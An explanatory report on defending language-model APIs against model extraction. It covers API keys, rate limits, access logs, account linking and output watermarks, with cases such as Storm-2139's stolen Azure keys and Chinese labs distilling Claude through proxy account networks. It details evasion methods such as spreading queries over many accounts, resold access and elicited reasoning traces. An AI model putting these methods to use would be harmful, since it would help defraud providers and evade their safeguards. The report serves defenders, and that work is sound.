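# Defences against model theft at the serving layer: API keys, access logs, query detection and output watermarks

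## How a model is copied through its API, and what the serving layer can see

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their strongest language models on computers they control and sell access through an application programming interface (API). A customer's program sends text to the API and receives the model's answer. The customer never gets the model's weights, or parameters, which are the numbers set in training that the model uses to compute its answers. But a customer who collects enough answers can use them to train another model to behave like the first. Security researchers use the term "model extraction" for copying a model's abilities or parameters by querying it.

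MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, describes the attack in two steps in *ATLAS* (2026), its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The attacker queries the model repeatedly and collects its outputs in a dataset, then trains a separate model on that dataset. The provider can observe the querying but not the training, which happens on the attacker's own machines. Most defences therefore sit in the serving layer, meaning the provider's systems that authenticate a request, run the model on it and return the output. MITRE lists breaking into those systems to steal the model's weights as a separate technique.

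### The path of one request

Suppose an insurance firm runs a help page where policyholders can ask questions. When a policyholder types one in, the firm's software adds some instructions and a passage from the policy document, then sends the whole text to an AI company's API. This kind of software is an agent wrapper, which is application code around a model (prompts, tools, filters) that calls the serving layer through its API. The request also includes the name of the model, a few settings such as the maximum length of the answer, and an API key, a long secret string that belongs to the firm's account.

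The serving layer first looks up the API key. If the key is valid, the provider can link the request to an account, to whatever it learned when the customer opened that account (a name, a means of payment, perhaps an identity check), and to the network address the request came from. The provider still does not know who typed the question, and a valid key does not show what its holder intends to do with the answer.

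The serving layer then checks the account's quota. It counts the requests and tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes) that the account has sent in the last minute or day, and refuses or delays any request over the limit.

The provider also writes an entry in its access log, the record of who sent which request, when, from where and through which account. *Input threats*, part of the security guidance from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), lists what such an entry may hold: the time, a session identifier, the request rate, the input, any warning signals, the model version, the output and any filtering applied. How much of this a provider keeps depends on privacy law and its contracts. A provider that has promised not to store a customer's prompts can still count that customer's requests, but it cannot read the prompts later.

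Screening software then examines the input. It can recognise some kinds of misuse from one request, such as a request for help with a weapon. Extraction is harder to recognise because a question about the excess on a car policy reads the same whether a policyholder or a thief sent it. Only a series of questions can reveal the thief. OWASP suggests looking for inputs that seem systematic because they are very random, very uniform, or spread over the entire range of possible inputs.

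After screening, the model generates the answer one token at a time. It computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns these logits into probabilities. The probability of token *i*, whose logit is z_i, is e^(z_i) divided by the sum of e^(z_j) over all tokens *j*. For example, three possible tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0 would have probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A random draw picks one token according to these probabilities, and the model repeats the calculation for the next. Many current models first write a reasoning trace, the text in which they work out the answer. At this step the provider has all the logits, the random numbers used in the draws and the unedited trace, and it can keep all of them on its own machines.

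Finally, the serving layer returns part of this material. It always returns the answer, usually with a token count for billing. Some services also return the probabilities of the most likely tokens or a summary of the reasoning. Once the response is sent, the provider has no technical control over what the recipient does with it.

### Turning answers into a second model

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. (Security papers often call the teacher the "victim" and the student the "surrogate".) AI companies commonly use it to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. It is legitimate when the teacher's owner permits it, and otherwise it is a form of extraction.

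For example, a thief might send the teacher the question "What is 15% of 80?" and receive "10% of 80 is 8 and 5% is 4, so the answer is 12." The thief stores the question and answer as one training example. Given the question and the answer up to its last word, the student might at first assign the token "12" a probability of only 0.2. The training program computes a penalty, the negative natural logarithm of that probability (−ln 0.2, or about 1.6), and adjusts the student's weights to reduce it. Once the student assigns "12" a probability of 0.9, the penalty is about 0.1. The program does this for every token of every stored answer. If the examples are varied enough, the student also gets better at questions that were not among them.

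Text alone is enough for this. If the API also returned the teacher's probabilities, say 0.95 for "12" and 0.03 for "8", the thief could train the student to reproduce the whole distribution and would learn more from each query.

*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sets up a text-only version of the attack as a benchmark. Its attack experiments use a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the teacher, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the student, and a standard budget of 1,000 queries. By comparison, the real campaigns against Anthropic's Claude that PromptRiskDB (an unofficial mirror of ATLAS) records for February 2026 used about 16 million queries.

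### Abilities, reasoning traces, parameters

What a provider has to protect depends on what a thief wants from the teacher. The most common target in the recent literature is an ability, such as writing code or solving mathematical problems. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) points out that copying one valuable ability is much cheaper than copying a general assistant, because the queries need to cover only one field.

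Such a copy can be measured by its capability, which is how well the student solves tasks, or by its fidelity, which is how closely its answers match the teacher's. One student can be more capable than another but less faithful to the teacher. Suppose a teacher solves 80 problems out of 100. One student also solves 80, but partly different ones, and gives the teacher's answer on only 65. Another solves 75 and gives the teacher's answer on 95, including all 20 of the teacher's mistakes. A competitor who wants a product would choose the first student, while somebody who wants to rehearse an attack on the teacher, for instance by finding messages that get past a spam filter, would choose the second. OWASP also notes that an attacker can experiment on a private copy without rate limits or monitoring.

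Reasoning traces are valuable training data because they show a student model how to reach an answer. In the arithmetic example, the teacher's answer happened to include the working. On hard problems, the working may run to many pages while the answer is a single line, so a student that sees only the answer has to work out the steps itself. Providers therefore often hide or summarise the traces. They can't protect the model's abilities by withholding its answers, because the answers are what they sell.

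Some thieves want the parameters themselves, and research on stealing models from commercial APIs began with attacks that could recover them. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, studied services at which customers uploaded data, had a small model trained on it, and paid for predictions. Most of these services returned a confidence value with each prediction. For a logistic regression, a simple model that sorts inputs into two classes, that value is

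p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β)),

where *x* is the input and *w* and *β* are the secret parameters. Rearranged, the formula reads ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β, which is a linear equation. Take a model with a single input feature. The thief sends x = 0, receives p = 0.269, and computes β = −1. The thief then sends x = 2, receives p = 0.5, and so knows that 2w − 1 = 0 and w = 0.5. Two queries have given away the entire model. With *d* features it takes *d* + 1.

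Tramèr and colleagues copied a logistic regression on Amazon's service with 650 queries in 70 seconds, and a decision tree on the service of BigML, a smaller company, with 4,013 queries in about 35 minutes. Both copies agreed with the original on every input tested, although the researchers had trained the original models in their own accounts. They also tested a defence in which the service returns the class label without a confidence value. Their attacks then needed up to 100 times as many queries, but the copies still matched the originals on more than 99% of possible inputs for several types of model.

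Nobody can solve for all the parameters of a large language model in this way, but researchers later recovered a single layer of some OpenAI models from token scores. Collecting a model's answers and training on them, which had worked for small models, also worked for text. MITRE records that in 2020 a group at the University of California, Berkeley, used the public interfaces of translation services to train a replica of nearly the same quality.

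### Two tests for where a protection belongs

Requests to the insurance firm's help page pass through the firm's software and then the AI company's, so either company could install protections. To decide where a control belongs, it helps to ask whether an attacker could bypass it by calling the API directly, and whether the layer has the data the control needs, such as the traffic of all accounts or the token probabilities.

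API keys and account checks belong in the serving layer because only the provider can refuse a key, and only the provider holds the details given when the account was opened. The insurance firm can make its policyholders log in, but a thief with his own API account never sees that login page. OWASP recommends making accounts harder to create, for example through identity verification, because attackers open many of them to get round per-user limits.

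An attacker can weaken a per-account rate limit by using many accounts. In OWASP's example, an attack that needs 10,000 queries takes about 167 hours from one account limited to one query per minute, but 100 minutes when spread over 100 accounts. OWASP therefore advises limiting total use as well as use per user, key or session. A wrapper can cap its own users, but it cannot set a total across the provider's other customers. The provider can, but a total cap low enough to stop a thief may also turn away honest customers at busy times.

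The same difficulty affects logs and the detectors that read them. Diao and colleagues describe an attacker with *K* accounts who sends *T* queries through each, getting *K* × *T* answers while every account looks like an ordinary customer. The insurance firm's log covers only one key, but the AI company's log covers all of its accounts, so an analyst there can look for shared payment details, matching schedules or similar prompts. Even the AI company's log can be incomplete, because cloud companies also serve models that other firms developed. If a thief buys access to one model from two sellers, each seller logs only some of the queries.

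Detection by volume can also flag legitimate customers, wherever it runs. Extraction looks like heavy use across a wide range of inputs, but a company testing a new product may produce the same pattern. OWASP warns that alarms based on this pattern always need further analysis.

A wrapper can delete token probabilities before it displays an answer, but this achieves nothing if the API returns them to anyone who requests them. The provider can withhold them from everyone, round them, or return fewer of them. It can also limit reasoning traces, which a wrapper may never receive.

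Measures that alter the answer itself need access to the generation step. Some change the choice of words to make the text worse training material. Diao and colleagues' method controls the random draws without changing the token probabilities, so that similar questions from different accounts yield related answers. The provider needs its own sampling software and a count of similar questions for each account, and a wrapper has neither. An output watermark is a statistical pattern placed in generated text with a secret key and detected with the same key. It usually works by adjusting the token probabilities. A wrapper could add its own mark by swapping words in finished text, but only in the answers that pass through it.

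The word "watermark" has a second meaning in security guidance. OWASP recommends model watermarking, in which the developer trains a hidden marker into the model so that the owner can recognise a stolen copy. OWASP considers this weaker evidence against extraction than against theft of the weights, because the marker typically responds to unusual inputs that a thief collecting normal answers would not have sent.

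One kind of protection works outside the request path. An investigator can ask the teacher and a suspect model the same probing questions and compare their answers. This requires access to both models, but the provider need not have changed anything it served.

### What a wrapper can still contribute

The bypass test assumes that the attacker can get an API account. Some attackers cannot, or would rather not pay for one, so they query the model through someone else's application. MITRE lists this indirect route alongside direct API access. Because these queries pass through the application, its developer can help defend the model.

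The most important task is to keep the API key out of client code. If the insurance firm puts its key in a web page or mobile app, anyone who inspects the page or unpacks the app can read it. They can then call the API directly at the firm's expense, and the provider's log will attribute the traffic to the firm. The remedy is to keep the key on the firm's own server and have the page or app send its requests there.

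A wrapper should also set quotas for its own users. The provider's quota applies to the firm's whole key, so without per-user limits one visitor could use up everyone else's allowance.

The third contribution is information about end users. A busy help page sends thousands of varied questions through one account, which to the provider resembles extraction. If the wrapper attaches a stable, pseudonymous identifier for each end user, the provider can distinguish many people asking two questions each from one person asking ten thousand, and can block that person without cutting off the firm. But the provider can't verify these identifiers, so a reseller working for thieves can invent as many end users as it likes.

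A firm that runs a model on its own machines also operates a serving layer, and if it offers the model to outsiders, it has all the duties described above. It has an advantage if its application is the only way to reach the model, because controls placed there then pass the bypass test. If anyone can download the model, there is no reason to steal it, and only the firm's own additional training is worth protecting.

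Published guidance partly supports this division of labour. OWASP allows a provider to leave rate limiting or access control to the deployer, the firm that builds on the model, when that is more practical, provided that the parties document who is responsible. For extraction, this arrangement is sound only if the deployer controls every route to the model. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* names extraction through an API as a risk to language-model applications and lists fifteen countermeasures, including rate limits, logging, restricted token probabilities and output watermarks, but does not state which layer should implement them. A developer building on another company's API cannot implement several of them. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the 2026 edition keeps unbounded consumption as its sixth risk.

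MITRE labels countermeasures by technical category and by the stage of a system's life, such as deployment or monitoring, but not by operator. PromptRiskDB lists logging and less precise numerical outputs among the countermeasures for extraction. MITRE's *SAFEAI Full Report* draws on standards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and covers how to choose security controls for the risks that AI adds to a system.

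Liu and colleagues sort defences by whether they inspect queries, modify answers or examine trained models. The table below adds controls that act before a query reaches the model, and the wrapper's own measures.

| Measure | Layer | What it observes | What it changes | Prevents, detects or proves copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API keys and account checks | Serving layer | Key, identity and payment details | Who may send requests | Prevents access without an account |
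| Rate limits and quotas | Serving layer; wrapper for its own users | Requests and tokens, per account and in total | Speed of collection | Prevents fast copying; slows the rest |
| Access log | Serving layer | Sender, time, origin and, where retention rules allow, content | Nothing in the answer | Detects; supplies evidence afterwards |
| Detection of extraction queries | Serving layer | Series of queries, within and across accounts | Nothing until an alarm, then access or speed | Detects |
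| Limits on returned data | Serving layer | Nothing about the sender | Removes or coarsens token probabilities and reasoning traces | Prevents some attacks; makes others dearer |
| Altered outputs | Serving layer | Token probabilities or random draws; in some designs, queries across accounts | Wording of answers, or how answers to different accounts relate | Aims to prevent a good copy |
| Output watermark | Serving layer | Token probabilities when writing; a suspect student's text when testing | Choice of words | Helps to prove copying |
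| Comparison of trained models | Neither; an investigator does it later | Answers of teacher and suspect to the same questions | Nothing | Helps to prove copying |
| API key kept on the firm's server | Wrapper | Nothing | Where the key is stored | Prevents outsiders from using the firm's account |
| End-user identifiers | Wrapper sends them; serving layer uses them | Which end user sent a request | Nothing in the answer | Helps to detect |

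## Stolen keys for Azure OpenAI and what key rotation can stop

A thief who copies a customer's API key can query the model as that customer. In July 2024 Microsoft discovered people doing this on Azure OpenAI, its cloud service for OpenAI's models. The group, which Microsoft calls Storm-2139, used the keys to make prohibited images, not to copy a model. Its methods of stealing and reselling access would also work for a thief who wanted training data.

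### The Storm-2139 case

Most public information about the group comes from Microsoft, which sued the group's members. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) contains allegations, not court findings. It alleges that the group took API keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Microsoft's accounts of how the group did this differ slightly. Its blog post *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) says the group scraped exposed credentials from public sources, while the complaint says the exact way the group obtained all the keys is unknown. Programmers sometimes leave keys in published source code, where automated tools can search for them, but thieves also take keys from private systems they have broken into. Microsoft had evidence that at least one defendant had been active on a website that trades in breached data.

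Microsoft divides the group into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them, often at several levels of service and price; and users, who made the images. One of the two main programs, de3u, ran on the user's computer and offered a simple form for sending prompts to DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator. The other was a reverse proxy, a server that passed messages between the users and Microsoft. Together they produced requests that carried a stolen key and imitated a real customer's traffic, so users needed neither a key of their own nor programming skill.

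The size of the operation is uncertain, though a tipster told Microsoft's lawyers that one proxy had more than 3,500 users. Microsoft also alleges that one defendant's proxy used what appeared to be stolen Google keys.

Microsoft discovered the thefts while investigating the use of customers' keys to generate prohibited content. Azure OpenAI runs classifiers over prompts and outputs and looks for customers with repeated violations, so a group making sexual images of celebrities risked detection. A thief copying a model would send ordinary questions, which these classifiers would not flag. Three users whom Microsoft added to the lawsuit in February 2025 had gained access but had apparently broken no content rule.

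When Microsoft discovered the scheme, it revoked the group's access and added countermeasures, according to Masada's January 2025 announcement for the company, *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content*. Microsoft had filed its lawsuit on 19 December 2024, and a federal judge in Virginia authorised it to seize a website central to the scheme, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). Microsoft wanted the site partly as evidence of who ran the operation and how it made money. In February 2025 it named four defendants, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing criminal referrals.

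The large distillation campaigns against Anthropic's Claude ran through fraudulent accounts, so they are not examples of a model copied with stolen keys, and neither is Storm-2139. A stolen key would still suit a model thief, because the victim is billed for the queries and the logs record them under the victim's account.

### Five ways to limit a stolen key

An Azure API key consists of 52 random letters and digits. Even with only lower-case letters, there would be about 10^81 possible keys, so nobody can guess one, but anyone who copies a key can use it just as its owner does.

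Scheduled rotation limits how long a stolen key stays useful. The owner creates a new key, installs it in every program that needs it, and cancels the old one. Microsoft advises customers who keep using API keys to regenerate them "on a regular cadence".

Revocation means cancelling a key as soon as the owner or provider learns of a leak. Deleting the key from the web page or file where it appeared is not enough, because somebody may already have copied it, and the owner can't always tell. On 1 June 2024 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and applications, disclosed unauthorised access to secrets that its users had stored there, and advised affected users to rotate their credentials. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) points out that the disclosure does not establish that the intruders took or misused every secret, but users still had to treat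 them all as exposed.

Short-lived tokens expire without anybody having to cancel them. (Here a token is a temporary credential, not a word fragment that a language model reads.) A program proves its identity to an identity service, which issues a token valid for, say, one hour. The program includes the token in its requests and obtains another before the hour is up. Microsoft recommends its own identity service, Entra ID, over API keys for software in regular use. If the program proves its identity with a permanent password, however, a thief can steal that password and request tokens indefinitely. Newer systems avoid this by having the computing platform confirm the program's identity, so there is no permanent password to steal.

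Key scoping restricts what a key can do. The insurance firm from the earlier example could use a key that works only with one inexpensive model and only from its own server's network address. A thief could not use that key to copy the provider's best model, or send requests from any other address. But scoping by type of operation cannot block extraction without also blocking normal use, because both consist of sending prompts and receiving answers. Restrictions can also fail. Microsoft designed Azure OpenAI to deliver a customer's content only to the address the customer had specified, and it alleges that Storm-2139's software got round this.

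A spending limit caps the damage per day or month. Suppose the firm's help page needs 2,000 responses a day and the firm sets a limit that covers 3,000. A thief can then take 1,000 a day without interrupting the help page. If he takes more, the page stops working before midnight, which hurts policyholders but also alerts the firm to a problem. A limit closer to normal use leaves less for a thief, but is more likely to cut off the firm itself on an unusually busy day.

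### How much a thief can collect

A shorter key lifetime reduces the number of responses a thief can collect. If the firm replaces its key every 90 days and the key leaks at a random moment in that cycle, it has 45 days left on average. A thief who collects 10,000 responses a day would get 450,000 in that time. A one-hour token would have 30 minutes left on average, enough for about 200 responses at the same rate. In general, a thief who collects *r* responses a day with a credential that lasts *T* days will get an average of *r* × *T* / 2 responses.

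This assumes that the thief starts at once. If he takes *d* days to find the credential, his average haul falls to *r* × (*T* − *d*)² / (2*T*) when *d* is less than *T*, and to zero otherwise. The table applies both formulas to a thief who collects 10,000 responses a day.

| Lifetime of the credential | Average time left after a leak | Responses if the thief starts at once | Responses if he finds it after three days |
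|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 45 days | 450,000 | about 420,000 |
| 30 days | 15 days | 150,000 | about 120,000 |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 35,000 | about 11,000 |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 5,000 | 0 |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | about 200 | 0 |

Even with the one-day key, a thief who starts at once can send more than the 1,000 queries in Liu and colleagues' benchmark. Matching the 16 million queries of the campaigns against Claude would take about 36 leaked 90-day keys or roughly 77,000 one-hour tokens.

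The calculation also holds the thief's query rate constant, but a shorter key lifetime gives him a reason to query faster. If the account's quota allows 1,000 responses a minute, he can collect 30,000 in half an hour. Short-lived keys therefore also need a rate limit.

A more serious problem is that many leaks are ongoing. A thief with lasting access to the firm's server can take each new token as it arrives. And if the firm's own software publishes the key, it will publish the replacement too. *Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) found that 62% of the exposures in websites' JavaScript code appeared only in compiled bundles, the files that build software assembles for publication, so a developer who searched the original source code would not have seen the key there. Until somebody repairs the build process, the next key will end up in the same file.

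### How long leaked keys keep working

Demir and colleagues scanned about 10 million websites as they appeared in September 2025 and tested the keys they found for 14 services. They found 1,748 working keys, including 181 for OpenAI. They then searched archived copies of the same pages and found that the working keys had been visible for 12 months on average. An attacker collecting 10,000 responses a day could gather 3.65 million in that time.

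This average gives too much weight to long exposures to describe a typical leak, because a scan on one date is more likely to catch a key that stays up for two years than one that disappears after two days. On the other hand, exposures that were still going on at the time of the scan would last longer than the researchers could measure. The scan's main count also leaves out many strings that look like keys. The researchers found 1,037 strings in the format of an OpenAI key, but only 18% of them worked. They attribute the failures mainly to keys that had already been revoked or rotated.

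The security company GitGuardian searches public code on GitHub for secrets. According to its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), nearly 70% of the secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2025, and just over 64% still worked a year later. Owners therefore disabled fewer than one in ten of the surviving secrets during 2025. GitGuardian puts the share still valid at 66% for secrets from 2023, 70% for those from 2024 and 77% for those from 2025.

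GitGuardian sells software for finding and managing leaked secrets, so it benefits when the problem looks large. Its 64% figure also covers all kinds of credentials, not only keys for AI models. For AI services alone, it reports detecting 1,275,105 leaked secrets in 2025, 81% more than in 2024. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* cautions that a similar count from one vendor depends on how the vendor defines secrets and removes duplicates, and that finding a credential does not prove that it still worked or that anybody misused it.

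The figures of 18% and 64% are compatible because they come from different samples. Demir and colleagues tested every OpenAI key visible on one date, including ones that had stopped working years earlier. GitGuardian retested only secrets that had worked when it first checked them. Neither figure gives the average life of a leaked AI key. But a key rotated every 90 days cannot still work after a year, let alone four, so both studies found many owners who do not rotate their keys at all.

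Warning the owners helps to some extent. After Demir and colleagues emailed the affected organisations, about half of the exposed credentials disappeared within two weeks. The researchers also note that Google Cloud and Azure respond to public exposures by disabling leaked keys automatically, notifying their owners, or both.

### Whether scheduled rotation is worth the outages

Many teams leave old keys in place because changing a key breaks any program that somebody forgot to update. As GitGuardian describes, a company may have copied one key into several code repositories, build systems and software packages, and shared it with suppliers. The insurance firm might replace the key on its help page but overlook a program that summarises claims every night, which would then fail.

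A critic can add that regular rotation gives the firm little security for the work involved. Under a 90-day schedule, a thief who uses a stolen key at once still collects 450,000 responses on average. Rotating every 45 days would double the number of risky changes and still let the thief collect 225,000, far more than many extraction experiments use. On this view, the firm should focus on preventing leaks and revoking leaked keys quickly.

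Somebody has to notice a leak before the key can be revoked. In the Storm-2139 case, Microsoft discovered the misuse because the images broke its rules. If a thief sends unremarkable questions and stays below the spending limit, nobody may notice for months. Rotation ends the thief's access even if nobody detects it. A firm that rotates keys regularly also knows which programs use them, so it can revoke one in an emergency with less risk of breaking something.

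To avoid outages, GitGuardian recommends automating key rotation. Programs fetch their credentials from a central vault, so nobody has to update copies by hand, and where possible they switch to short-lived tokens tied to the program's identity. Short-lived tokens also reveal mistakes sooner. A new program that cannot renew a one-hour token fails within an hour of its launch, probably while its developers are still watching, whereas one with a hard-coded key may fail 90 days later, when they have forgotten how it works.

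With automation, every program that depends on the identity service loses access to the model if that service is down for more than an hour. Some older software and outside services also accept only a fixed key. GitGuardian recommends the transition but sells products for it, so it has a commercial interest. For a firm that can make the change, though, the outage objection is much weaker, and a thief collects on average hundreds of responses from a single leak instead of hundreds of thousands. Where a fixed key has to stay, a tested rotation procedure combined with a narrow scope and a low spending limit is a reasonable second best.

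### An attacker who opened the account himself

All of these lifetimes limit theft only if the thief and the account holder are different people. Rotation works because the provider gives the new key to the account holder and the thief is left with the old one. If the thief opened the account, he receives the new key. With 90-day keys, he copies the new one into his program on day 90 and continues. With one-hour tokens, his program requests a new one every hour, as an honest customer's program does. If he collects 10,000 responses a day and the account stays open, he has 3.65 million after a year.

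Key rotation also does not stop a reseller who uses his own accounts, because each new key goes to him. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes a commercial market in discounted access to leading models. The market serves customers in regions that the providers exclude, although the providers' terms forbid such resale.

Scoping and spending limits also do little when the attacker chooses the settings. The provider can impose its own limits on an account, but the attacker can open or buy more. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* describes a group in Vietnam, Storm-1152, that created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts and sold them to other criminals. These were general Microsoft accounts, not ones for an AI service. Microsoft reports that seizing the group's infrastructure reduced fraudulent sign-ups by about 60%.

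Revocation can stop an attacker's own account, but only after the provider has worked out what the account is for. No customer will report a stolen key, and there may be no forbidden content to raise an alarm, so the provider has to find the evidence in its access log.

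## What access logs revealed about the account networks distilling Claude

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic published some findings from its own logs. It reported that three Chinese AI companies had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (an exchange is roughly one request and its answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not offer commercial access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, so none of the three could simply open an account in its own name.

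That averages about 700 exchanges per account, roughly a third of what the insurance firm's help page handles in a day. Anyone inspecting the accounts one at a time could easily have missed the campaigns, because much of the evidence was in what the accounts had in common.

### The log fields that gave each campaign away

DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic. They had identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and coordinated hours. Anthropic suspects load balancing, which means spreading requests over many accounts to work faster, keep going if any one account is lost and attract less attention. Anthropic then traced the accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek using request metadata, which is the information sent with a request's text, such as the time, the network address and the software that sent it. Anthropic does not say which metadata identified the researchers.

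Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of different types and reached Claude by several routes, which made the campaign harder to recognise as one operation. Metadata again linked the campaign to the company, because it matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

Anthropic traced one distillation campaign to MiniMax through request metadata and signs in the infrastructure behind the requests, then compared its timing with the company's public product roadmap. Anthropic found the campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Many accounts with no declared connection switching together is stronger evidence than a quick switch alone, since honest customers also try new models on the first day.

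For all three campaigns, Anthropic also compared the IP addresses of the requests. For some of them, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic says it has high confidence in each attribution.

Investigators have to examine the content of requests to tell whether a lab's employees were collecting training data or just using Claude for their work. A hundred programmers who each sent 50 coding requests a day would produce 150,000 exchanges in 30 days, as many as Anthropic's minimum figure for DeepSeek. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which is a way to produce training examples. Other prompts had Claude grade answers against a scoring guide, so that the grades could guide another model's training. Programmers who only wanted coding help would have little reason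 to send either kind of prompt in bulk.

### How accounts become one actor

To link accounts, an analyst treats each shared attribute as a possible connection and looks for groups of connected accounts. The table shows five invented accounts, of which a thief controls the first four and the fifth belongs to the insurance firm.

| Account | Payment card | Network address | Sending pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
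| 1 | Card P | Address X | Bursts on the hour |
| 2 | Card P | Address Y | Bursts on the hour |
| 3 | Card Q | Address Y | Bursts on the hour |
| 4 | Card R | Address Z | Bursts on the hour |
| 5 (insurance firm) | Card S | Address Z | Office hours |

If the analyst joins any two accounts that share anything, all five end up in one group. The insurance firm would lose its access because its server and the thief's fourth account send requests through the same cloud company's address. A stricter rule might demand either a shared card or two weaker matches. That rule joins accounts 1 and 2 by their card, and accounts 2 and 3 by their address and timing. Accounts 1 and 3 then belong to the same group even though they share only a sending pattern. The insurance firm stays out, but so does account 4, which the analyst can catch only with some further evidence, such as near-identical prompts. (Statistical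 tests on the content of queries can supply it.)

Strict rules matter because a large provider has so many pairs of accounts to compare. A million accounts make about 500 billion pairs. If two unrelated accounts have a one-in-a-million chance of sharing some attribute, about 500,000 pairs will share it by accident. Requiring a second match that occurs by chance in one pair in a thousand cuts the accidental matches to about 500 if the two attributes are independent, but often they aren't. Two departments of one honest company may share both a card and an office address, so an analyst also has to check what a group of accounts is doing before the provider bans it.

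Linking accounts shows that someone runs them together. Identifying the operator is a separate step, and it is harder when the labs rent their access.

### Proxy networks

Anthropic says the three labs reached Claude through commercial proxy services, which run networks of accounts and resell access to many hidden customers. Anthropic calls the larger networks "hydra clusters" because whenever it bans an account, a new one takes its place. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with other customers' requests.

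An analyst who links such accounts correctly has therefore found a reseller, but still has to work out which customer sent each request. According to Anthropic's later report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), some of the accounts through which the Chinese technology company Alibaba reached Claude also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Alibaba's requests at least shared a fixed prompt, which its software inserted into each one.

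The September report names seven Chinese labs and describes very different ways of spreading requests across accounts. Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 860 per account. Xiaomi sent over 400,000 requests in 20 days through more than 1,500 accounts, or about 13 a day each. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days through 5,380 accounts, or about six a day each. A daily limit low enough to stop Moonshot's average account would also stop almost every paying customer.

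Resellers' low prices attract ordinary users as well as labs. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* summarises an investigation by ChinaTalk, a think tank, which found Claude tokens on sale in China for as little as 10% of the usual price. Some sellers pool free credits, resell unused quotas or split one subscription among several people, while others open accounts with stolen credit cards. ChinaTalk relied largely on interviews and circumstantial evidence, and some of its claims lack independent confirmation.

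### Identity checks at sign-up

Because banned users return under new names, Anthropic has tried to make it harder for them to open new accounts. In February it said it had strengthened checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters exploited most. By September its systems could also require proof of identity from existing accounts that showed signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, such as China, Russia or Iran. Anthropic bans accounts that fail the check.

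The grey market sells ways around identity checks. Its suppliers include verification platforms that provide phone numbers, brokers who create false credentials, and people who hand over their own biometric data. The checks work mainly by raising the thief's costs. If, for illustration, a convincing false identity costs $20, then 24,000 accounts cost $480,000, or about three cents for each of the 16 million exchanges. A lab might pay that to save months of research. But the cost per exchange doubles if the provider bans each account after half as many exchanges, so identity checks are more useful when the provider detects misuse quickly.

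Anthropic's checks and bans also affect honest customers, who lose time, hand over personal data and sometimes lose access. Anthropic has not published how many legitimate accounts these measures have affected. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, warned that many measures against distillation would probably flag legitimate activity by mistake. She heads a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023.

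### OpenAI's letter and the agencies' advisory

OpenAI made similar accusations on 12 February 2026, eleven days before Anthropic, in a letter to the US House Select Committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. OpenAI said that people using accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had developed ways round its access restrictions, including third-party routers that hid where requests came from. According to The News, a Pakistani newspaper that drew on Reuters, OpenAI also said in the letter that DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect the outputs of American models automatically for distillation.

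Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes passages describing networks of unauthorised resellers much like the ones Anthropic found. OpenAI added that Chinese developers had moved from simply extracting reasoning to longer processes, in which they generate synthetic data, clean it and train a model on preferences between answers. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had already claimed in January 2025 that DeepSeek trained its R1 model partly on ChatGPT.

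On 8 September 2026 three US government agencies (the FBI, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA) took up the accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies name DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and say these companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

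The agencies list several routes to the models. Some requests go straight to the developers' own APIs, and others go through cloud companies or through aggregators, which offer many developers' models behind a single API. Labs get around regional restrictions through proxies that the agencies call "transfer stations". They also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of programmers, because a flat monthly fee can be much cheaper than paying per token. When a provider blocks one route, the labs' software switches to another. The software also checks the quality of the answers for signs that a provider has tampered with them.

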